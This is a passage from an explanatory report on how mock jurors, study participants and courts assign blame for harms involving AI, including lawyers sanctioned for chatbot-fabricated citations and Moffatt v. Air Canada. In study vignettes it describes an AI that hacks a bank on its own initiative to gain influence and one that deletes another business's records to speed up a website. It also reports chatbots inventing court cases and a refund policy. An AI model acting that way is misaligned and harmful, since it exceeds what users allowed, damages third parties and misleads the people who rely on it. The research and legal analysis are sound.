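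The two sets of results are compatible because Nyilasy and colleagues compared two humans who had different partners, whereas Carro and Lagnado compared a human with an AI in the same story. Both patterns appear in the bank experiment about discriminatory lending. Participants with an AI partner took 48 points of responsibility and left 52 to the AI, so they took slightly less than the AI but more than the 41 points taken by participants with a human partner.

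In the other bank experiments the human got more than half the points, and the results there do conflict. The bank stories didn't specify who had made the error, while the hacking story specified that the AI "took the initiative". People may assume that a human was in charge unless they learn otherwise. No experiment here has tested this by varying how much people know about the cause. If this is right, the consultant gains little by merely mentioning a chatbot. A record of the conversation proving that the consultant asked for real studies and the chatbot made one up should help more.

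### An AI assistant compared with no assistant

Neither of these designs includes a person who worked without help. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) came closer, with a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approached from the right. The driver's car had an AI assistant that gave advice either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The story's versions also differed in whether the assistant was on or off and whether the driver crashed. Each of the 746 participants read one version and rated the driver and the assistant separately on a scale from −100 to 100.

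After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible and the assistant 47 points more responsible if the assistant had been on. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or only vibrated the wheel, and participants mostly regarded it as a tool in either case.

In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI with a warning device that did not use AI. People rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the device was on, but the difference was not significant in the main analysis. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share out responsibility only when AI is involved. For the driver, that conclusion is too strong, because the follow-up had far fewer participants and a 17-point drop is not clearly different from the 28-point drop with the AI. The evidence is firmer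 for the technology, since people held the AI assistant more responsible when it was on but did not do so for the ordinary device. People may hold a driver somewhat less responsible when any warning system is on, whether or not they blame the system.

The assistant also got more credit than blame. Participants rated the active assistant's responsibility 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the car crashed, and when the crash was avoided, they held the assistant and driver about equally responsible. The assistant's presence lowered the driver's rating by 43 points when the crash was avoided but by only 28 when the car crashed. If the same holds for written work, using a chatbot would reduce a consultant's credit for a good report more than their blame for a bad one.

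### Fault that an AI cannot bear

Since no court can make an AI pay, jurors who blame one have to put its share of the fault somewhere else. Nguyen and colleagues asked their 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidental harms before and after the AI dropped out. Each juror judged two of four invented lawsuits, in which the victim had lost $100,000 and sued both the user and the deployer of an AI system:

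- A fan used an AI system and some ordinary voice-cloning software to make recordings of an influencer crying that she had been kidnapped. A scammer played one of them to her husband, who paid a ransom without calling her.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI's diet plan that a friend had given him, ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor first, and damaged his kidneys by also fasting on the friend's advice.
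- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system for feedback. The system later reproduced long excerpts for strangers, and the publisher cancelled the author's contract.
- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to speed up a slow website. It made space by deleting the business records of a neighbour who shared the server.

Jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. Of the 190 jurors who answered enough factual questions correctly on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors did so more often in the two cases where the deployer's product had helped to cause the harm (about 40% of judgments on the manuscript and 37% on the lost data) than in the kidnapping case (16%) or the diet case (10%).

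Some jurors treated the AI as independent of the company behind it. One gave it 65% of the blame for deleting data without checking with anyone, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35% in the same case but noted that it could only delete files if the deployer's settings allowed it. Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story (correlations of about 0.1). This is compatible with the evidence that an AI gets more blame when it seems to have a mind, because those experiments varied how the AI itself appeared.

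Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI could not be legally at fault, and asked them to redivide the fault among the other three. For the manuscript, three jurors had all assigned 10% to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. One of them moved all of the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another scaled up the remaining shares to total 100%, giving 12% to the author, 47% to the deployer and 41% to the editor.

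The remaining juror assigned 25% of the blame to the author, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the editor. The deployer's share fell by ten points even though there was one fewer party to blame. If each side bears the cost of its own fault, the author would recover $75,000 under this juror's division and $90,000 under that of the juror who moved the AI's share to the deployer. The deployer would owe $30,000 under the first division and $55,000 under the second.

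Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's fault ends up with the victim or the user. How common it is depends on who one thinks should bear the fault. If the deployer should bear all of it, leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%). The fault went to the user alone in 31 of the 71, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17.

The other benchmark keeps the three remaining parties' shares in the same proportions. If the AI's share was *a* per cent and another party's was *s* per cent, that party's new share should be 100*s* / (100 − *a*). The editor's 35% then becomes 35 / 0.85, or about 41%. By this benchmark, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), with 13 to the user alone, 10 to the victim alone and 3 to both. The count excludes two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, because the other parties had no shares to scale up.

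Both benchmarks have support in American law. An employer is liable for the whole share of an employee who causes harm at work, so a court that treated the AI like an employee would assign its share to the deployer. When one of several wrongdoers cannot pay, courts and statutes usually redistribute that wrongdoer's share in proportion to the others' fault. Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to either benchmark.

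For a user, the proportional benchmark is more informative because it separates jurors who turned against the user from those who only filled the gap left by the AI's share of blame. Jurors turned against the user in 16 of 95 judgments. Even when they did not, the user's percentage often rose, and the user may have to pay for the increase. These figures cover only the quarter of judgments in which jurors had blamed the AI. Across all 389 judgments, leakage occurred in 18% by the stricter benchmark and in 7% by the proportional one.

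The experiment has no version in which a person caused the same harm without AI, so it cannot show whether jurors would have judged the editor less harshly for leaking the novel in some other way. The jurors all had university degrees and decided alone, whereas real juries deliberate and hear lawyers argue about whom to blame.

### Small shares and large sums

A few percentage points of fault can decide a lawsuit in American states that set thresholds. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing, and in some other states the cutoff is 50%. Thresholds can also work against defendants. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the entire award from any defendant who is at all at fault, which helps if the others have no money. A milder version applies only to defendants who are at least 51% at fault.

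These rules make leakage more serious. Suppose a juror assigns 45% of the fault to the victim and 10% to an AI. If the AI is left out of the case and the other shares are scaled up to total 100%, the victim's share rises to 50%. In a state that bars recovery at 50% fault, the victim's award on a $100,000 loss drops from $55,000 to nothing, even though the juror's view of everyone's conduct is the same.

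Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors who understood such a rule would adjust their findings to avoid an unfair result. They taught some jurors one of the four rules and taught the rest only rules without thresholds. All the jurors then divided the fault one last time, while an on-screen calculator showed who would pay what. Knowing about the threshold raised the chance of a finding on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points, depending on the rule, but none of the four effects was statistically significant. The combined effect was 3.9 points, which was just significant (p = 0.036).

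Jurors rarely crossed a threshold. Those who had learned about one did so in 10 of 258 judgments, and those who had not did so in 3 of 131. Nine of the ten crossings helped the victim. The jurors who crossed a threshold and gave reasons did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's share for the leaked novel from 10% to 51%, just enough to make the deployer pay for everything, now assuming that it had led the editor to believe the manuscript was safe. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and called this a small adjustment.

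Based on this evidence, Nguyen and colleagues propose applying joint and several liability to deployers and users who handle generative AI carelessly. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to find a blameless company at fault merely because it can pay. The experiment tested that point fairly well, since 88% of the judgments in that part began with the deployer at zero fault, so a small increase would have made it liable for the whole award. It tested contributory negligence poorly, because only 23% of judgments began near the threshold. The proposal would help a victim if jurors had shifted blame from the AI to a user who could not pay, but not if they had shifted it to the victim.

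### Companies that blame the algorithm

Customers and the public seem to judge a company less harshly when an algorithm made the mistake. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that consumers react less negatively to a brand after a harmful error by an algorithm than after one by a person, because they see less of a mind in the algorithm and so hold it less responsible for the harm.

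The advantage shrinks when the algorithm seems more human. Consumers were less forgiving if the company had given it human features, if it used machine learning, or if it did subjective work or dealt with customers directly. A company that gives its chatbot a name and a friendly manner may therefore lose some of this advantage. In *When Algorithms Go Bad*, a summary for managers, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi advise companies to publicise that technology supervises their algorithms, because consumers then react less negatively after an error. They advise against publicising human supervision, since that presumably gives people someone to blame, even though human supervision may be the better safeguard.

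Discrimination follows a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies about companies whose hiring favoured men over women. People were less outraged when an algorithm made the decisions than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. They also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's choices. However, companies got less praise for reducing inequality with an algorithm than through their employees.

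These findings, in which an algorithm's lack of a mind excuses the company, seem to conflict with the bank experiments, in which an AI's lack of autonomy increased the employee's share of responsibility. The most likely explanation is that only the bank experiments asked participants to divide a fixed total. Consumers who rate a brand can simply be less angry, but participants who use a slider to divide responsibility between two parties must assign all 100 points, so any points the AI loses go to the human. The studies also differ in who is blamed. A prejudiced manager makes the company look prejudiced, and taking the manager out of the scenario removes that motive. An employee working with an AI has no such motive to remove, and is the only human participants can hold responsible.

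A company can still be liable when its AI's error provokes less outrage. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow this. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

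Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer named Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, which the chatbot had linked to. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

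Air Canada had in effect tried to shift the blame first to the AI and then to the victim, much as some of the mock jurors did. A trained adjudicator rejected both arguments. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but its reasoning would apply to a council that publishes a false report on its own website. It applies less directly to the consultant, who sold the council a report and promised nothing about a chatbot's accuracy, though a client would have even less reason to check a professional's references than a passenger has to check an airline's web pages.

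Legislators have also made it harder for companies to blame the AI. The European Union's new product liability rules let a victim claim full damages from any one of the businesses liable for a defective AI product, and leave those businesses to divide the cost among themselves. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 divides liability for discriminatory automated decisions between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. People may be less indignant about a biased algorithm than about a biased person, but under these rules that does little to reduce its owner's liability. In a survey cited by Nguyen and colleagues, people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected the developers to pay more.

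### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure of a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

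The idea implies that the human gets more blame than their control over the outcome warrants, and that the company gets less. In the bank experiments, people did shift responsibility towards the nearest human, even when that human was themselves. But nothing in the story suggested that the employee lacked control, and participants couldn't use the slider to blame the bank or the AI's supplier, though they might have if given the option.

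In the version of Carro and Lagnado's experiment where the AI set its own goal, the human, Brown, had very little control. He only told the AI about his political projects and his hope of raising money for them. The AI concluded that money would increase its influence and hacked the bank without being asked. Participants still rated Brown's blame at 49 out of 100, the same as when he had asked for the money. This is the best evidence for a moral crumple zone in these experiments, though participants blamed the AI much more, at 73.

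In another experiment, the story included the AI's developer, a company that had skipped safety tests that might have revealed the danger. Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, although users were supposed to watch it continuously. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Brown's at 36. Brown's rating was 13 points lower than in the version without a developer, even though he had been more careless. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, Brown's blame fell to 28. Adding each new party seems to have reduced the user's blame, although participants rated everyone separately and did not have to lower one rating to raise another.

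Brown is therefore most exposed to blame when nobody describes what the company did. That may be why the idea came from accident investigations, where an operator's last actions are easier to describe than years of design decisions. This pattern would give companies a reason to say little about their own testing, and accused users a reason to ask about it.

The other experiments support only parts of the idea. Some mock jurors shifted the AI's fault to the user, as Elish would predict, but almost as many shifted it to the victim, who wasn't operating anything. Longin and colleagues found that an active AI assistant reduced the driver's responsibility. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, as well as Bigman and colleagues, found that the company gets less blame for an algorithm's error, but neither team set out to measure whether an employee gets more.

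An official would be a good example of a moral crumple zone if the council named them as the reviewer of its automatic reports, gave them two hundred a day, and dismissed them when one turned out to be false. Residents who knew only that a human had signed the report would probably think the dismissal fair. The consultant who pasted in the false reference is not a good example, because looking up the study would have taken a minute and nobody stopped the consultant from doing it.

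## Lawyers who file false citations

The consultant with the chatbot is invented, but many lawyers have done much the same thing. They ask an AI system for past decisions that support their argument, paste the answer into a brief (a written argument to a court) and file it. The judge then finds that some of the decisions do not exist. Judges penalize lawyers for this and publish their reasons, so these cases provide evidence from real sanctions, which the experiments could not. They should be compared with cases in which lawyers filed false citations without using AI, but few of those are on record.

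### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In American federal courts, lawyers' duty to check their citations comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs or files a paper in a civil case certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first federal case about citations invented by AI, the judge held that a fake opinion is not existing law. A lawyer who cites one without looking it up can therefore break the rule even if they sincerely believe the case is real.

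The Rule 11 certificate concerns the signer's own checking, whoever wrote the text. Signers have long relied on drafts by junior lawyers and paralegals, and on old documents that their firms keep for copying, so a rule that excused them whenever somebody else did the drafting would excuse most of them. Rule 11 normally makes the law firm responsible as well. In *Versant Funding v. Teras* (2025), a judge in Florida wrote that lawyers cannot delegate the checking of citations to "AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology". *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), a study of Rule 11 and AI, proposes that the rule's advisory committee add that lawyers cannot delegate it to another person either.

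Under the path model, the signature establishes that the lawyer had a duty to prevent the error, and the lawyer could have prevented it by searching a legal database. Whether a chatbot or a paralegal drafted the sentence should therefore not affect whether the lawyer broke the rule, though it can affect the penalty, which is at the judge's discretion.

According to Rodriguez, judges' discretion over sanctions has changed several times. The original 1938 rule applied only to lawyers who acted in bad faith, and judges rarely used it in its first forty years. In 1983 the Supreme Court replaced bad faith with a test of reasonableness and made sanctions compulsory. Critics complained that this discouraged lawyers from trying new arguments, and in 1993 the Court made sanctions optional again. Since then, a sanction may be no heavier than needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position.

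Under Rule 11, an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. Judges can also raise the matter themselves, but the committee's notes reserve this for conduct "akin to a contempt of court", and some appeals courts have concluded that the judge must find bad faith in those cases. In other courts, carelessness is enough. In *OTG v. Ottogi* (2025), a New Jersey case involving AI, the judge relied on an appeals court ruling that a Rule 11 sanction "requires only negligence, not bad faith".

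Some states have their own version of Rule 11. Bar authorities also enforce rules of professional conduct, which require lawyers to be competent and to show candour, which means telling the court the truth and correcting earlier false statements. Judges also have an inherent power to punish misconduct, which they can use for papers that Rule 11 does not cover, such as requests for evidence from the other side.

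### False citations without AI, or with AI in doubt

A brief in *Gutierrez v. Lorenzo Food Group* (2026), a wrongful termination case in New Jersey, attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them and cited decisions that had been bad law for decades. Judge Evelyn Padin spent months investigating whether AI was the cause. She concluded that nobody had used generative AI, Above the Law reported in *It's Not An AI Hallucination — It's Lazy Editing Of A Human Paralegal*. A former associate had told the paralegal drafting the brief to cite the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey. The paralegal kept quotations from other courts' decisions but attributed them to Third Circuit cases.

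The lawyer who signed the brief had read only the first draft. When Padin ordered an explanation, he and the paralegal filed sworn statements blaming the former associate for the false citations. Padin wrote that he might have avoided a financial penalty if he had investigated promptly and given the court a full account the first time. She imposed the penalty and ordered him to take two courses, one on ethics and one on AI, because he had repeatedly said he was unfamiliar with the technology. In her view, he was responsible for the brief's accuracy "regardless of whether it was a person or a large language model" that made the errors.

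Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, the firm that won the sanctions motion, reports in *GRSM Team Prevails on Sanctions Motion in New Jersey Wrongful Termination Case* that Padin found breaches of the conduct rules on competence and oversight, tied the payment to the defence's costs, and refused to remove the lawyer from the case.

*In re Eric Chibueze Nwaubani* (2026) is a disciplinary decision by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Nwaubani cited a nonexistent Supreme Court decision while representing a worker in a discrimination appeal. He denied using generative AI and said he had meant a similarly named case about employee benefits. His reply brief then cited two more nonexistent cases. He said he had meant other decisions, including a regulator's action against a commodities company and a lawsuit over an injury at a horse farm, neither of which had much to do with discrimination.

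The judges found that Nwaubani had broken a conduct rule of the District of Columbia, where he had his office, against seriously interfering with the administration of justice. They wrote that a mistaken citation would not automatically break the rule, but found that citing three nonexistent cases did, because their details were so different from those of the cases he claimed to have meant. They did not decide whether he had used AI, since the rule applies to such a brief "no matter how it is done, whether through generative AI or not". They publicly admonished him but did not fine him.

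*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, includes *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual* (2025). An insurer's lawyers in Missouri corrected their two worst citations within a week and blamed typing errors and poor eyesight. The judge found this "simply not credible", since whole names, dates and database numbers were wrong. The court later accepted a technical audit that pointed to a human source for the errors, according to Charlotin, but still imposed a $1,000 fine and costs and ordered one lawyer to withdraw.

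The next table compares these three cases with four in which AI generated the false citations. The details of the California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, come from the ABA Journal.

| Case | What was false | Source | What happened next | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gutierrez* (2026) | Quotations attributed to the wrong cases | A paralegal | The lawyer blamed a former associate | Payment tied to the defence's costs; two courses |
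| *Nwaubani* (2026) | Three nonexistent cases | Undecided; the lawyer denied using AI | He offered substitutes of little relevance | Public admonishment |
| *Gittemeier* (2025) | Two false citations and several misquotations | A human, according to an audit | The lawyers corrected the worst errors but gave an explanation the judge did not believe | $1,000 fine; costs; one lawyer had to withdraw |
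| *Mata* (2023) | Nine nonexistent cases | ChatGPT | The lawyers tried to hide where the cases came from | $5,000 fine; letters to the client and to judges named in the fakes |
| *Noland* (2025) | Invented citations and quotations | AI | The court raised the problem, which the opponents had missed | $10,000 |
| *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools* (2025) | Nonexistent cases, and real ones that did not support the argument | AI | The lawyer gave a more accurate explanation only at the hearing | $3,000 fine; disciplinary referral |
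| *Versant Funding* (2025) | One nonexistent case | AI | The lawyers withdrew it without explanation and admitted using AI only after a court order | $1,500 in fines; $5,000 in fees; a course |

The sanctions in the first three cases fall within the range of the other four. Gittemeier's opponents lost a lawyer over errors the court attributed to a person, a more disruptive penalty than the fine in *Mata*. Nwaubani paid nothing for citing three nonexistent cases, while the lawyers in *Versant Funding* had to pay for citing one. There is no clear pattern by whether the errors came from AI or a person, and seven cases from different courts could not establish one.

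*Lipe* is the AI case most like *Gutierrez*. The lawyer outlined the arguments but left the drafting to a paralegal and a contractor, and checked none of the citations. The judge in *Lipe* imposed a fine and reported the lawyer to disciplinary authorities, while Padin ordered a payment and two courses. The judge in *OTG v. Ottogi*, who sits in the same federal court as Padin, also went further than she did. He or she ordered the lawyer to pay $3,000 and tell the client, made a disciplinary referral, and struck the filing.

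The kinds of sanction probably differ because of how the matter came before the judge, rather than because some lawyers used AI. The defence in *Gutierrez* had filed a motion for sanctions, and under Rule 11 a judge can award legal fees only when a party has done so. In almost all the AI cases that Rodriguez lists, the judge raised the matter without a motion, which leaves fines as the usual way to make the lawyer pay. The fee awards he records range from $1,485 to $85,567.75, and half are above $5,000. The New Jersey lawyer's bill could easily exceed the $3,000 fines.

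### How many AI cases there are, and what they cost lawyers

Charlotin started the database in April 2025. He includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by AI, and a few in which somebody alleged it. eDiscovery Today (2025) counted 149 cases in June 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 by November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth.

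Many entries do not involve a sanction, because Charlotin also lists warnings and orders to explain. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 524 American entries for 2025. Of these, 97 (19%) ended in a monetary sanction and 59 (11%) in a disciplinary referral. In the first seven months of 2026, the shares fell to 9% and 3% of 668 entries. Some recent cases may still be open, so the drop does not prove judges have become more lenient.

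Most of the American entries concern people who represented themselves, and judges often give them only a warning. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the database in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 158 (27%) listed a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 (20%) listed a professional sanction. The largest sum was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported, and the court called this a cover-up.

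These sums combine fines with payments towards the other side's legal costs. In *Lewis v. Eagle County*, for example, the $28,000 in Charlotin's database consists of a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs. Rodriguez's tables separate the two. They cover 50 federal cases between June 2023 and November 2025 in which a court decided whether to sanction a lawyer under Rule 11 for hallucinated material:

- In 43 cases the court imposed sanctions under Rule 11, and in two more it used other powers.
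- In five cases it imposed none.
- In 31 cases the sanction included a fine, ranging from $250 to $7,500 with a median of $2,000.
- In 13 cases the court referred the lawyer for discipline.

With fees added to fines, the median payment in these tables is $2,750, so Vaquill's figure of $3,000 seems about right. Rodriguez's sanction rate of 90% is much higher than the share in Charlotin's database because Rodriguez left out cases that ended in a warning. A lawyer whose AI errors a judge notices is therefore much less likely to pay a fine than Rodriguez's tables alone suggest. There was no disciplinary referral in *Gutierrez*, and most sanctioned AI users in the tables received none either.

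Records from other countries are thinner. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classified 64% of British entries as people representing themselves and only 18% as lawyers or their firms. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay the Ontario regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) believed this was the highest figure in the country. In another Ontario case, a judge began contempt proceedings against a lawyer but stopped them without a fine, partly because press coverage had already served their purpose.

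### What the records leave out

Charlotin states that he does not track false citations more broadly. His database can therefore show how often judges fine lawyers who used AI, but it has no comparison group of lawyers who made the same error without it. Comparing the median AI fine with *Gutierrez* means comparing hundreds of cases with one that reporters noticed because it was unusual.

People now also look for errors with methods that work best on AI's mistakes. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the main legal research databases have begun to mark hallucinated citations. Charlotin has built his own automated reference checker. A nonexistent case is easy to spot, but the New Jersey paralegal's swap was harder to catch because the quotation and the case were both real. Suspicion of AI also exposes human errors. The Fourth Circuit opened disciplinary proceedings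 against Nwaubani because it was concerned that AI might have produced his citations. Before 2023, judges might have treated the same citations as sloppy work and done nothing.

Many cases cannot be placed confidently in either group. Vaquill found that the AI tool was unidentified or only implied in 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. Charlotin lists *Gittemeier* as implied AI use even though the court accepted the audit. Lee warns that an entry in the British tracker does not establish that anyone used AI. Plain mistakes in the data are a smaller problem. When Stanford CIS (2025) checked 117 entries, it removed only three, two because they involved people without lawyers and one because it was a duplicate.

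Lawyers who deny using AI cause a worse problem. If some of them are lying, any set of "human" errors will include AI errors by lawyers who hid their AI use. Judges punish concealment, so sanctions for human errors could look heavier than they really are. If lawyers who admit to using AI are unusually candid, sanctions for AI errors would also look lighter than they really are.

Cases from before chatbots would avoid that difficulty. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a formal reprimand of a government lawyer who had misleadingly shortened quotations from earlier decisions. A reprimand is lighter than the fines most sanctioned AI users have received, although her conduct looked more deliberate than theirs. But this is only one case, and changes to Rule 11 limit how far back a comparison can usefully go, because judges had to find bad faith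 before punishing a violation in 1970 but had to punish any violation in 1990.

Zhao and colleagues could estimate AI's contribution to false scientific references because they checked papers from before and after chatbots appeared. A similar check of court filings would show how many nonexistent cases lawyers cited before chatbots and what judges did about them. Until someone does this, the claim that AI users receive heavier penalties will rest on a handful of cases that did not involve AI and on judges' explanations.

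### Whether judges overreact to AI

Some lawyers think those explanations already show a bias. In *New Panic Over Old Mistakes*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, Sutherland argues that AI produces citation errors faster and in greater numbers but has not created a new type of error. Lawyers have long copied from old documents without updating them, and some cases have become standard references for points they do not support. She wonders whether judges punish AI errors partly because using the tools feels like cheating, or offends their idea of how people should produce legal writing.

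The case that critics cite most is *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in Alabama. *Reasonable or Overreach?* (Artigliere and Hamilton, 2025) describes how three experienced lawyers at a large firm filed two routine motions with five false citations. One partner had added the citations from ChatGPT, against the firm's policy. The lawyer who signed the motions trusted the partner's edits, and the head of the group only skimmed one motion. Neither knew that anyone had used AI. All three admitted the error, and the firm checked 2,400 citations in 330 other filings and found no other fakes.

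Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to show the decision to their clients, colleagues, opponents and the judges in their other cases. She found their conduct "tantamount to bad faith" and acknowledged that her sanctions went beyond those in earlier AI cases. She used the court's inherent power because Rule 11 does not apply to motions about the exchange of evidence.

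Artigliere and Hamilton point out that the motions did not misstate the law and that the other side suffered little harm beyond the work of exposing the errors. They compare the case with *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), in which lawyers from two large firms filed a document containing AI errors, then a corrected version that repeated most of them. The retired judge handling that dispute charged the firms about $31,000 but did not punish or name the individual lawyers. Artigliere and Hamilton add that judges sometimes withdraw rulings that contain false citations, and that hardly anyone calls this bad faith. The Fourth Circuit also made an error when it disciplined Nwaubani, since its notice to him listed a real case as nonexistent.

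The critics' best evidence is the case of the two Alabama lawyers who did not know ChatGPT had been used. They trusted a colleague's text without checking it, as the lawyer in *Gutierrez* trusted a paralegal's. They were removed from their case and he stayed on his, although they had been more candid with the court. If the partner had copied the false citations from an old brief, it is hard to believe that Manasco would have made the two lawyers send her decision to every client. But the comparison involves only two judges, one of whom was unusually severe. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who is not the author of the Rule 11 study, jokes that "lawyers have been hallucinating well before AI" and thinks many of his colleagues have overreacted.

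Defenders of heavy sanctions point to the number of AI errors and the time they take up. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a Texas judge whose busy court has few resources for finding false citations, and a New York judge who had to research lawyers' misconduct with AI when he should have been settling a routine point of procedure. Fake citations can also affect rulings, as in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), where a Georgia trial court decided a case based on them before an appeals court caught the problem.

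Under the argument from volume, a court could fine an AI user more than the supervisor of a careless paralegal while blaming them equally, since Rule 11 ties sanctions to deterrence. Rodriguez argues that small fines have not deterred lawyers, because AI saves them time and money and the chance of punishment seems low. Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Lawyer Fined $5,000 for Second Misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one lawyer in the *Bunce* case in Pennsylvania paid a $2,500 fine in 2025 and was back before the same judge in 2026 for a second AI error.

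The penalty needed to make lawyers check their citations depends on how often courts catch the errors. Suppose that checking a brief takes $500 worth of a lawyer's time. If one unchecked brief in ten leads to a penalty, a lawyer who cares only about money will check only if the penalty is more than $5,000, because a tenth of that is $500. If half do, the penalty need only be more than $1,000. The median fine is large enough only in the second case, although damage to a lawyer's reputation adds to the penalty in both.

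Better detection of nonexistent cases therefore weakens the argument for severity. That argument is stronger for errors that are hard to find, including misattributed quotations like those in *Gutierrez*, whoever makes them. Critics can also reply that the problem is small. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered, and Artigliere and Hamilton compare the number with the millions of papers that American courts receive each year.

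Sanctions could explain the fall in new cases during 2026, but Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. The growth before 2026 does not prove that sanctions failed, because far more lawyers had started to use AI and more judges were looking for errors.

### Carelessness in place of fraud

Using AI can also help a lawyer by making it believable that a false citation was an honest mistake. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's personal lawyer, wanted a New York court to end its supervision of him early. He found three cases with Google's chatbot Bard and passed them to his lawyer, who cited them without checking. None of them existed. Because the judge had raised the matter himself, the law in that region allowed sanctions only if he found bad faith. He found none and sanctioned neither man.

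Like the consultant, a lawyer who got a false case from a chatbot may have believed it was real. In courts that require bad faith, that belief can prevent a sanction, as it did again in *Hall v. Academy Charter School* (2025), where a New York lawyer had cited three nonexistent cases and the judge likened the facts to *Cohen*. In courts where negligence is enough, the belief can only reduce the penalty.

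A lawyer gets this kind of protection from not knowing about the error, so relying on a human assistant can provide it just as well. The New Jersey paralegal knew that the quotations came from other courts, but the lawyer who signed did not, and Padin faulted the lawyer for poor supervision and for his explanations afterwards. Judges also have not treated the absence of AI as proof of lying. They punished the lawyers in *Gittemeier* and *Nwaubani* without finding that anyone had invented the cases on purpose, though by denying that he used AI, Nwaubani gave up the most plausible innocent explanation for three nonexistent cases.

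A lawyer can lose the benefit by trying to hide the error. *Mata* was heard in the same federal district as *Cohen* and also involved false cases from a chatbot. But the judge found bad faith because the lawyers had deliberately avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court. Judges in later cases, such as *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), have also linked the size of the penalty to the lawyer's honesty.

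Recklessness falls between fraud and simple carelessness. In *Versant Funding*, the judge found no bad faith but fined the lawyers for reckless disregard of their duties. Manasco treated recklessness as nearly equivalent to bad faith. As warnings about chatbots spread, failing to check a chatbot's output looks less like an innocent mistake and more like taking a known risk. Legal software sellers' claims do not seem to change this much. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), the lawyers argued that LexisNexis had advertised its AI tool as free of hallucinated citations, but the judge still fined them $3,500 and reported them to the bar.

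Courts still excuse some lawyers, however. Judge Choe-Groves (2026), sitting in the federal court in Delaware, declined in August to sanction a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted arguments without proper review. She accepted his explanation and that he understood how serious the error was, but warned that another incident in the case might bring sanctions. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in another case in the same court, a magistrate judge sanctioned two lawyers $3,000 over AI-generated citations but spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

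This leniency gives a lawyer who invented a case a reason to blame a chatbot. A judge who suspects this can ask for a record of the conversation, which an honest user should usually be able to produce.

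## Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

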